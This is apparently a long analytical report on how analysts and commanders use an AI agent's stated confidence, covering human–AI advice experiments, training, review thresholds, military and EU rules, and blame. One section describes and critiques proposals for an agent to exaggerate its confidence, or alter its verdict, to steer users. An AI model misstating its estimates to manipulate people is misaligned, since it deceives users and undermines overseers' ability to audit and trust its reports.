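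> The vessel is likely (70%; ICD 203 band 55–80%) to be carrying prohibited cargo on its present voyage. The office's agent, version 4, made this estimate at 14:00 on 3 March. It was right about 141 of 200 past ships that it rated between 65% and 75%. Confidence in the analysis is low because the estimate rests on one nine-hour gap in the position reports. Satellite pictures appear to show grain at the dock. The estimate assumes that the ship made an unrecorded stop during the gap. The probability should rise to about 95% if the port authority confirms that the ship stopped there, or fall to about 20% if it reports that the ship did not. The estimate was 55% that morning, before the ownership records arrived.

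Staff should not let a second AI system rewrite this text to fit a report template, since even a change from "likely prohibited" to "unlikely to be legal" can alter what readers believe. Software can store the nine items in fixed fields and copy them unchanged. Any version shortened for a slide or a radio message should keep the probability, its origin, its date and the warning about the evidence: "Prohibited cargo likely (70%), agent's estimate, 3 March. Confidence in the analysis is low." It should also carry a reference number so that recipients can find the full statement before acting.

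## Preparing people to use the agent's confidence

A commander can receive a sound confidence statement intact and still make a bad decision, because she has to combine it with what she already believes. In most experiments on this step, people answer a question, see a machine's answer, and then decide whether to change their own. The results show habits that an office should expect in its own analysts, and training corrects only some of them.

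### How people weigh an agent's answer

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 89 people estimated the shares of blue and orange in a display. About half were students and the rest came from an online panel. After each estimate, participants saw a recommendation, answered again and learned the true share. The recommendations were accurate at first, became much less accurate for 20 trials, and then recovered.

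| Recommendations | Error of first answer | Error of recommendation | Error of second answer | Weight people gave it | Best weight (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Degraded | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Errors are averages in percentage points. A weight of 0 means that people ignored the recommendation, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. If the two sets of errors are independent, the best weight is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of both variances. (The last column also assumes that people's errors follow a bell curve.)

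People gave the poor recommendations about the right weight and the good ones far too little. Copying the good ones would have cut their average error by more than half. Trust also recovered slowly. After the run of poor recommendations, people's second answers were worse than at the start, even though their own first answers had improved.

For 36 of the 89 people, the rule that best fitted their behaviour in both accurate phases was to move a fixed share of the way towards the recommendation, however far away it was. The same rule fitted another 41 best in one of the two phases. An analyst who averages probabilities like this will arrive at too low a probability when she and the agent agree. In the earlier example, independent verdicts of "prohibited" at 85% and 90% combined to 98%, but averaging them gives only 87.5%.

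These participants saw no confidence figures and had to learn the machine's reliability from experience. Giving people more information seems to help less than one might expect. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in accuracy, in average confidence and in how well their confidence tracked their correctness. The researchers compared each final answer with the best answer someone could have given using all the same information.

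People adjusted to different advisers and benefited from their advice, but they gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight. They also failed to apply what they knew about an adviser's overall record to individual cases. Both errors persisted when the researchers told participants about the adviser's qualities and their own, and participants missed the most potential benefit when the adviser was good. An office therefore can't expect a reliability label beside the agent's confidence figure to be enough.

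When people never learn the right answer, they tend to judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that this works fairly well if the two make independent errors and misleads people if they share errors. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the analyst is right with probability *a* and the agent with probability *b*. If their errors are independent, they agree on this share of cases:

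*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

An analyst who isn't told the outcomes will probably trust an agent that shares her mistakes more than one that is more accurate. If she is right on 70% of ships, she would agree only 62% of the time with an agent that is right on 80% of them, but every time with an agent that is right on 70% and makes exactly her mistakes.

### Confidence that drifts towards the agent's

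An agent's confidence figures can also change how sure the analyst feels about her own work. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI system, then another 40 alone. The system was right on 80% of its cases and reported 80.4% confidence on average, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. People were right 64% of the time without its help.

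People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the system's while they worked with it, and stayed closer after the system was gone. The shifts were modest (0.42 and 0.30 standard deviations), and people's accuracy did not change to match. It made no detectable difference whether the system advised people, had an equal say in the decision, or decided by itself while they watched.

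The drift worsened most participants' calibration. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the system, so moving towards its confidence level widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. In the opening stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (*r* = 0.17). That link had disappeared by the joint stage, so a supervisor could no longer have used confidence to identify the better judges.

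Immediate feedback weakened the drift. Among people who learned the right answer after every case, the gap between their confidence and the system's did not change significantly from start to finish.

The experiment had no comparison group that judged all 120 cases without an AI system, so practice may explain some of the rise in confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some people whose confidence started above the system's became less confident, which practice would not explain, although very high ratings also tend to fall by chance.

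*Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, by Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, offers a cleaner comparison on a much smaller scale. Twenty people divided limited supplies among cities in a simulated pandemic, a task the researchers designed after consulting the UK Ministry of Defence. Each worked with one of two AI partners that made identical choices, but one partner reported confidence ten percentage points higher. People with the more confident partner gradually became more confident themselves, and their performance did not change. The results are preliminary, and the paper reports no statistical test of this difference.

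If the effect is real, an agent that overstates its confidence misleads the analyst about the ship she is assessing and also makes her too sure of her own judgment on later ships, including those she assesses alone.

### Cognitive surrender and time limits

Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give either right or wrong answers.

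In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

The second experiment added a time limit, which lowered people's performance when they worked without help. A correct chatbot made up for some of that loss, so a good agent is more valuable under time pressure, but a faulty chatbot still reduced accuracy. In the third experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but the pattern remained.

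The word "surrender" makes copying the chatbot sound more foolish than it is. If a right answer from the chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowers it by 15, the chatbot raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time. For an office, the rise in confidence is more worrying than the copying, because an analyst who feels surer for having copied a wrong verdict will pass on that confidence, and the commander can't detect the error from it.

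People resist bad advice better on some tasks than on others. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI system or people, and the guidance was wrong for half the faces. People given guidance attributed to AI were correct on about 76% of faces when it was right and 55% when it was wrong, compared with 67% for people in an earlier study who had no guidance. Results were similar when the guidance was attributed to people.

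Participants also reported their own behaviour inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the guidance had agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. To find out how far its analysts rely on an agent, an office should compare their answers before and after advice instead of using a questionnaire.

### Drone operators and misleading cues

Two British studies funded by the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory come closer to military work. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) put 17 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a drone flight. A marker appeared over each object on the ground, red if the AI system judged it a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves whether it was a target, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers had told them the system was imperfect.

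In simulated darkness, people were right on only 43.5% of the objects that the system had marked wrongly. The researchers combined the recorded answers into every possible eight-person team. A majority vote was right on 99.0% of objects when the cue was right and on 42.6% when it was wrong. Adding voters did not help when the cue was wrong, because everyone had seen the same cue.

Confidence was slightly more reliable than the decisions, but not reliable enough to be useful. When the cue was wrong, confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy (*r* = 0.158), and people who rated their confidence as very high were right only about 58% of the time. Giving more weight to confident members raised the accuracy of eight-person teams to 54.4%.

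Baker and colleagues also trained software to read the correct answer from participants' brain activity, which brought the simulated teams to 68.3% accuracy. The best individual in each team averaged 82.6%. An office that could identify such people beforehand would do better to rely on them than on the software, but the researchers could identify them only afterwards. All 11.7 million simulated decisions come from the same 17 people. Every object also had a cue, so the study did not measure how often participants would have been right without one.

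*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to compare an assistant that answered at once with one that took about a second longer.

| | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the cue | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| Share of cues that were right | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the cue was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the cue was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
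| Eight-person teams when the cue was wrong | 74.2% | 100.0% |

Operators resisted wrong cues better when the cues came late. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view. This is plausible, but the slow assistant was also more reliable, so the study can't separate the two effects. Some people may also have answered before the late cue appeared. Weighting operators' accuracy by how often each assistant was right gives an overall accuracy of about 79% with the fast assistant and 87% with the slow one. If the slow assistant had been right only 78% of the time and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy with it would have been 84%.

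Participants in this study also rated their confidence, but the paper reports no results for these ratings, so the effect of timing on confidence remains unknown. The two papers give identical figures for the participants' number, sex and age, so they may describe the same people.

### How far the results apply to trained staff

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore lead officers who distrust AI to trust it too much. However, the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people with different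 backgrounds in AI without testing the effect of training.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries made more than 60,000 judgments and were heavily overconfident. About two minutes of training helped somewhat. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that such officials would bring much the same overconfidence to a human-AI team as participants in online studies do.

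The best evidence that professionals can use a changing confidence signal comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 flight instructors fly simulated approaches with a system that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, and half saw its confidence as it changed. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer ice-related stalls, reversed their response more often when it wasn't working, and estimated the system's accuracy better.

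Even experienced people can rely too much on automation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed events that the automation did not flag and acted on false alerts. Some later remembered supporting evidence that had not been there.

The laboratory effects probably run in the same direction among government and military staff, since the experienced pilots made the same kinds of error as students do, but their size probably differs. An analyst with satellite pictures has more evidence for catching a wrong verdict than someone guessing a stranger's income, and a mistake may damage her career. She may also be tired, frightened or short of time, and none of these experiments reproduced a threat to the participant's life. Pearson and colleagues caution that military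 reconnaissance might produce different biases from an undemanding online test. An office should therefore measure its own staff on its own cases, and include some practice under realistic time limits.

### What training methods gained and cost

Most current users have had no such practice. According to figures Stanley gave Congress, only about one in forty GenAI.mil users had received training, and the figures do not show whether it covered confidence. If all 1.2 million users practised on 100 cases at a minute each, they would spend two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. It makes more sense to start with people whose decisions could lead to deaths or loss of liberty.

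Researchers have tested four methods that an office could use.

| Method | Gain in trials | Cost in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the advice | People copied fewer wrong answers | They also rejected more right ones, and liked the system less |
| Practise with feedback | Less drift, and reliance that followed accuracy | Distrust outlasted a spell of bad advice |
| Show the agent's errors | People checked more and followed fewer wrong instructions | They still missed problems that the system did not flag |
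| Ask for evidence against | Better calibrated confidence | Little extra perceived workload |

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the system's answer agreed with it less often, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording a finding first did not lengthen the task.

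Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others on 199 people. One of the others delayed the AI system's answer, and the other showed it only on request. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the answer and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which one they prefer.

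Having analysts judge first suits an office whose agent is often wrong in ways that they can detect. It is less useful when the agent's judgment is much better than the analyst's, because people already give good advice too little weight. It also does not prevent drift, which occurred in the income experiment even though participants always gave their own answer first. The main benefit may be the separate record of each member's judgment, which the office needs to decide how much weight to give each member.

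**Practising with feedback** is the only one of the four that clearly reduced the drift in confidence. The colour experiment also shows that people who learn the outcome after each case can change how much they rely on a machine within a few dozen trials. The office needs past cases with known outcomes, and these should include the agent's stated confidence so that the analyst learns how often it is right when it states 70% or 95%. The order of the cases matters, because a run of errors early in training could leave her distrusting a good agent for some time.

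An office can also copy the three stages of the income experiment. Analysts judge some past cases alone, then some with the agent, then some alone again. If their confidence is higher in the last stage than in the first but their accuracy isn't, the training has made them overconfident.

**Showing errors.** In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. People who experienced the aid failing during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, although this did not entirely remove the risk of misuse. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) used a flight simulation and found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not help them notice problems that the automation failed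 to report.

That limit is serious for targeting, because staff at Central Command reportedly took the absence of a warning as reassurance before the strike at Minab. Practice should therefore include cases where something is wrong and the agent gives no warning. People would probably learn more from encountering an agent's past errors unexpectedly than from reading a list of them.

**Asking for evidence against.** Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to write down reasons for and against their answers to general-knowledge questions. Only writing reasons against an answer improved calibration. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used a language model to argue against another AI system's recommendation. They found some evidence that groups then relied on the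 recommendation more appropriately, usually without feeling that they had much more work.

The analyst should write at least one reason against the verdict herself before asking the agent for more. A language model can produce a fluent objection to almost anything, so the number it offers is a poor guide to whether the verdict is wrong. An objection is worth her time if it names something she can check, such as a port call missing from the records.

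### Adjusting the advice to people's misjudgments

If people misuse sound advice in predictable ways, a developer could change the advice rather than how people use it. This is the "bonus" idea from Benjamin's seminar, in which agents improve teamwork by "compromising the accuracy of their advice". He gives no data for it, but people's habit of averaging shows how it could work.

Suppose the analyst puts the chance of prohibited cargo at 40%, the agent's well-tested estimate is 70%, and she always moves a share *w* of the way towards its figure. To bring her to the right answer, the agent would have to report:

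*her estimate* + (*agent's estimate* − *her estimate*) / *w*

Suppose a user is 40% confident and the agent honestly reports 70%. If she moves halfway toward the agent's figure, she reaches only 55%, and the agent would have to report 100% to bring her to 70%. If she moves only three tenths of the way, it would have to report 140%, which is impossible.

Milder versions have some support. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou trained a model to predict how people respond to AI advice, then used it to change the confidence that an AI system displayed. In four tasks with hundreds of participants, people's final answers improved when the system showed more confidence than it really had. Li and colleagues propose the reverse for overconfident users, who might become better calibrated by working with an AI system that expresses less confidence. Both proposals change only the confidence shown, whereas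 Benjamin's wording seems to allow changing the verdict too.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. Every format affects how people read a number, and a developer who knows that analysts discount good advice is arguably responsible for the resulting errors. A patient might not object to a doctor who stresses a risk more strongly because people tend to ignore it. When a task takes two seconds and only one operator will ever see the number, its effect on what the operator does may be all that matters.

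In government, more than one person usually reads an agent's reported confidence. Suppose the agent's true estimate is 85%, the analyst's is 71%, and she averages them. If the agent reports 85%, she arrives at 78%, just below the sanctions office's 80% threshold, and lets the ship pass, with an expected loss of 0.85 compared with 0.60 for boarding. If the agent reports 99% instead, she arrives at 85% and boards, which reduces the expected loss by 0.25. Now suppose the office learns that the ship belongs to a nuclear-armed state, which raises the threshold to 98%. A commander reads the agent's 99% in the file and boards, with an expected loss of 7.35 compared with 0.85 for letting the ship pass. The exaggeration has now increased the expected loss by 6.5, which is 26 times the earlier reduction.

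The correction can also stop working. It works only while the analyst's habit stays the same, but she will eventually notice that ships rated at 99% are guilty only 85% of the time. If she then gives the agent less weight, the developer has to exaggerate further to get the same effect. Meanwhile, her own confidence may drift towards the inflated figures. The correction would also worsen the decisions of a new analyst who already uses advice well.

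If the agent's stated 99% combines evidence with an allowance for the reader's habits, the office also loses the means of finding out what went wrong, because an investigator can't compare that figure with outcomes to learn how good the agent is. Exaggeration deliberately moves the agent's figures away from the observed share of correct verdicts, whereas rescaling them against past cases moves them closer, and anyone with the record can check the result. An official who discovers that the agent has misstated its estimates to steer her would also have good reason to doubt everything else it reports.

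The office can keep most of the possible gain without misstating anything. The agent reports 85%, the analyst records 71%, and software displays a combined estimate based on both members' past results, with a label explaining how it was made. The software can also tell her that on past cases she moved only halfway towards figures that deserved more weight. This information may persuade her less than a false 99% would, since participants in the moving-dots experiments kept favouring their own judgment even after researchers told them both sides' records. If the office finds that a loss remains, it can let the combined estimate decide routine cases and keep all three figures on file.

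## Setting who decides and who answers for it

An office that lets software decide routine cases must define which cases are routine. It usually does this with a deferral threshold, the confidence level below which the software must pass a case to a person. A deferral threshold determines who decides a case, whereas the sanctions office's 80% threshold determines whether a ship is boarded.

Suppose a wrong verdict causes a loss of *L*, a review costs *c* in staff time, and the reviewer is wrong with probability *e* on the cases she receives. If the agent's confidence *p* is well calibrated, accepting its verdict has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and a review has an expected loss of *c* + *e* × *L*. A review is therefore worthwhile when *p* is below:

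1 − *e* − *c*/*L*

If a review costs 0.04 and reviewers get 7% of these cases wrong, the threshold is 89% when a mistake costs 1 and 92% when it costs 4. If reviewers get 20% wrong, the thresholds fall to 76% and 79%, because review helps less when reviewers also struggle with hard cases. The office has to measure the reviewers' error rate, *e*, on the cases the agent would pass to them, which are probably harder than average.

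### When reviewers run out of time

The formula assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and has five reviewers, who each work eight hours and spend ten minutes on a case. They can review 240 cases, and the other 760 pass unreviewed. If the agent is right on 95% of those, 38 verdicts are wrong. If it states 95% confidence but is right on only 90%, 76 are wrong, and nobody notices the difference that day because those cases aren't checked. If breaks and meetings leave each reviewer six hours for cases, they can review only 180, and at 95% accuracy 41 of the remaining 820 verdicts are wrong.

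A manager could cut review time to one minute per case. Five reviewers could then look at all 1,000 cases in less than half their combined working day. Whether this helps depends on what they can notice in a minute. Suppose the agent is right on 70% of the 240 cases it is least sure about, and reviewers find 80% of its wrong verdicts when they spend ten minutes per case but only 20% when they spend one. Suppose also that they wrongly overturn 2% of right verdicts in both cases.

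| How the reviewers work | Wrong verdicts a day if the stated 95% is accurate | Wrong verdicts a day if it is really 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 110 | 148 |
| One minute on every case | 106 | 135 |
| Ten minutes on 240 random cases | 93 | 124 |
| Ten minutes on the 240 least sure cases | 56 | 94 |

When the 95% figure is accurate, one-minute reviews correct 22 wrong verdicts but make about 18 right ones wrong, for a net gain of only about four. Reviewers would have to find about two thirds of the wrong verdicts to match the results of ten-minute reviews of the cases where the agent is least sure. These detection rates are invented, and an office should measure its own. The table also shows the value of metacognitive sensitivity, since the same reviewers working at the same pace leave 37 fewer errors when they use the agent's confidence to choose which cases to review.

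A sixth reviewer could take on another 48 cases. If the agent is right on 90% of those, she would remove about three errors a day, which the office can weigh against her salary.

When some mistakes do more harm than others, the office should consider both uncertainty and potential harm in deciding which cases to review first. The benefit of a review, before subtracting staff time, is (1 − *p* − *e*) × *L*. Suppose *e* is 7%. Reviewing an 80% verdict whose failure would cause a loss of 1 has a benefit of 0.13, while reviewing a 90% verdict whose failure would cause a loss of 49 has a benefit of 1.47, so the office should review the 90% verdict first.

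### Oktenli's argument about authority

On the day of one-minute reviews, the office's records would show that a person approved or rejected every verdict. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, thinks such records can be badly misleading. Oktenli's argument in the 2026 op-ed *Military AI* has four premises.

He first claims that people often go along with a machine that reports high confidence, and sometimes abandon their own correct judgment. He cites no studies, but the experiments on cognitive surrender and with drone operators support this claim. He also accepts that people may switch a system off after one visible error. Under-reliance is probably more common than this suggests, since participants in the colour experiment gave accurate recommendations far too little weight even before they had seen the machine fail.

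His next premise is that a person who approves a score she can't interpret has not really decided. In his view, the machine has made the decision, she has "supplied a signature", and authority has moved without anyone choosing to move it. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this premise, and an office can partly check whether it describes its own reviewers. Reviewers who would approve anything the agent recommended have no effect on the outcome. The one-minute reviewers approve 98% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones, so they are fairly close to approving everything.

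Oktenli then argues that a percentage alone doesn't show the conditions under which it holds. A confidence of 87% is meaningful in situations like those the system was validated on and means almost nothing in a case unlike any of them, but the screen shows the same number for both. This is the best-supported premise, because distribution shift has this effect. He is less convincing when he describes every confidence score as a measure of how well a case matches familiar patterns. A score that developers have rescaled against known outcomes measures how often similar verdicts proved right.

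The last premise is that training can't solve the problem, because nobody can learn what a number means if its meaning keeps changing. This claim is too strong, since flight instructors handled simulated icing better when they saw a system's confidence change. But their display changed with conditions, which is close to what Oktenli wants designers to provide.

He concludes that a system should always report its confidence along with the range of situations in which it was validated and whether the present case falls within that range. When the case falls outside it, or when calibrated confidence is too low for the stakes, the system's authority to act alone should shrink automatically. Buyers can write these requirements into a contract and auditors can check compliance, which they couldn't do with an instruction to "trust the machine appropriately".

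In the sanctions office, the agent might be allowed to clear ships by itself on routes where it has several hundred past cases. For a ship unlike any in its records, it would still search and summarize, but the analyst would decide. The agent should probably also withhold its confidence percentage in these cases, because an analyst who sees "87%" beside a case may simply approve it, leaving the agent to make the decision in practice.

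### Instruments, crises and forgeries

People often rely on instruments they don't understand. A pilot may be unable to explain how her altimeter works, and few patients can judge a blood test, yet both make decisions based on the results. This is a good objection to Oktenli's second premise if "interpret" means understanding the mechanism, but a much weaker objection to his proposal. A pilot knows that her altimeter reads wrongly unless she sets it to the local air pressure, which is the kind of operating condition Oktenli wants displayed. Similarly, an analyst who knows that the agent was right on 141 of 200 similar ships can decide sensibly without knowing how it reached its verdict.

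A person can also exercise authority by choosing to rely on a better judge, as a patient does when she picks a surgeon for the surgeon's record and then follows the surgeon's advice. In an office, the official who sets the deferral threshold makes that choice for everyone else. Authority may therefore have moved from the analyst to that official, or to the developer if nobody in the office chose the threshold. This is easier to correct than a machine taking over, because a person can be required to sign off on the threshold.

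The more practical objection is that shrinking the system's authority could overload staff in a crisis. Suppose a war changes shipping patterns and 600 of the day's 1,000 cases fall outside the validated range. The reviewers finish 240 and leave 360. After five such days, 1,800 cases are waiting, or seven and a half days' work. If the reviewers try to keep up instead, they have four minutes per case, when the cases are hardest and they are probably most tired.

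The objection shows that the rule is incomplete, because the office also has to decide in advance what happens to cases that nobody has time to review. The sanctions office could let such ships pass, since missing an ordinary ship does less harm than wrongly boarding one. An airport that screens for explosives would have to hold an unreviewed bag. The office can also reduce the agent's authority in steps, so that in a crisis the agent keeps the cases where a mistake would do little harm and people take those where it would do more.

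Neither default works for a Patriot crew when a missile appears to be incoming. For threats like this, the conditions under which the system may fire have to be chosen and tested before deployment.

Another weakness of Oktenli's rule is that it protects against deception much less well than against unfamiliar cases. The system has to detect when a case falls outside its range, and a good forgery may look familiar. If it does, the agent would keep its full authority and display its usual confidence.

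### What the rules require

Four sets of rules cover most of the decisions discussed here. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs US weapons, and the law of armed conflict governs attacks. US civil agencies follow a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-21, and the European Union has its AI Act of 2024.

| Rule | What it leaves out | Must people be able to understand the system? | Must its stated confidence be calibrated? |
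|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Systems that are not weapons, and cyber capabilities | Yes, trained operators | No |
| Law of armed conflict | Decisions outside armed conflict | Not expressly | No |
| M-25-21 | National security systems | Yes, through staff training | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Yes, the people overseeing it | No |

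**Directive 3000.09** requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each strike. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That phrase is not in the directive, and it was not in the 2012 version either, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

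The directive's interface rules come closest to covering confidence signals. Displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and give transparent feedback on the system's status, and relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. A display that showed a badly inflated confidence score of 95% in large, clear type could meet the wording of the interface rule. The directive uses the word "confidence" only for the department's own assurance, from testing, that a weapon will work properly.

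One provision resembles Oktenli's proposal because it reduces a weapon's authority outside set conditions. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The provision doesn't expressly include low confidence as a reason to reduce that authority. The services must also monitor for changes in the system or its environment that call for new testing.

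Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or saturation attacks, in which too many missiles arrive for people to consider each one. These systems still need an operator who can intervene and must meet the general rules on human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

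The directive has a larger gap for software that only makes recommendations. It doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so an agent that ranks targets for a commander may fall outside it even if she accepts every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-driven process from detection to strike as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updated definitions.

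The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for robust, steerable and controllable systems that preserve clear lines of accountability. These aims are reasonable, but a supplier could meet them with an agent whose confidence percentages are wrong.

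Military doctrine seems to be moving towards less direct human control. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine presents these systems as a future development and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. With such systems, a person would have to notice an error and stop the action, which is harder than declining to approve it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that even human approval may not ensure control.

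**The law of armed conflict** binds whoever plans or decides on an attack, so it applies to recommendations as well as weapons. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, these people must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and a 2023 revision to its Law of War Manual added a similar presumption of civilian status.

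The treaty doesn't mention software or set a percentage for how much doubt is too much. Whether a commander may rely on an agent's 95% confidence depends on what else she could have checked. She may have done enough if she had only a minute, but if she had a day and never asked how often the agent is right when it reports that confidence, it is hard to see how she did everything feasible. The duty also covers planners, so a headquarters that schedules 1,000 strikes for the first 24 hours can't easily use the resulting shortage of time as an excuse.

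**US civil agencies** must follow minimum practices under M-25-21 for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices in some circumstances. A model that helps determine how closely officers supervise an immigrant would probably count as high-impact. An agency that tested such a model only for overall accuracy could comply without checking whether its high scores are more reliable than its low ones.

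Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring confidence signals that people can understand. Designers of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, "correctly interpret" the output, and override it or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, which includes some face matching, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if it would be disproportionate. Article 15 requires suppliers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions.

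A lawyer could argue that Article 14 indirectly requires calibration, because nobody can correctly interpret a stated confidence of 95% if answers given at that level are right only 80% of the time. This reading is plausible, but the article doesn't state it, and the duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply in late 2026. An accuracy figure for the whole system also doesn't show whether its confidence is reliable on a particular case.

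The military exclusion depends on how an office uses the system, not on who built it. A navy could use the ship-checking agent for defence without complying with Article 14. If a civil authority then used the same agent to decide who receives a benefit, the Act would apply.

None of the four rules expressly requires calibrated confidence, although three require in some form that people understand the system. An office that wants calibration has to put it in the contract. The contract could require, for instance, that verdicts shown with at least 90% confidence be right at least 90% of the time on cases inside the validated range, and that the agent show no percentage for cases outside that range.

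### Who takes the blame

A rule that a person must approve each decision also determines whom people will blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the approver's position the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, but in an automated system the nearest human may take the blame and so protect the technology and the organization behind it. Elish wrote in a 2019 paper that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally", as quoted in *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times.

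One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light on the control panel led operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. They made mistakes, but the panel's designers had given them a confident signal about something the equipment hadn't measured.

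The one-minute reviewers are in a similar position. With an accurate agent, they will approve and sign about 88 wrong verdicts a day. The manager who chose one-minute reviews could have predicted that number, but no reviewer could have predicted which cases would be wrong. If one of those verdicts leads to a death, an inquiry that starts from the reviewer's signature may never reach the manager.

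The British inquiry into the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado did better because it looked beyond the crew's decision to fire. The public discussion of Minab has been less useful so far. Palantir's disclaimer about the data and Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision could both be right, but neither establishes who should have made sure the records were current.

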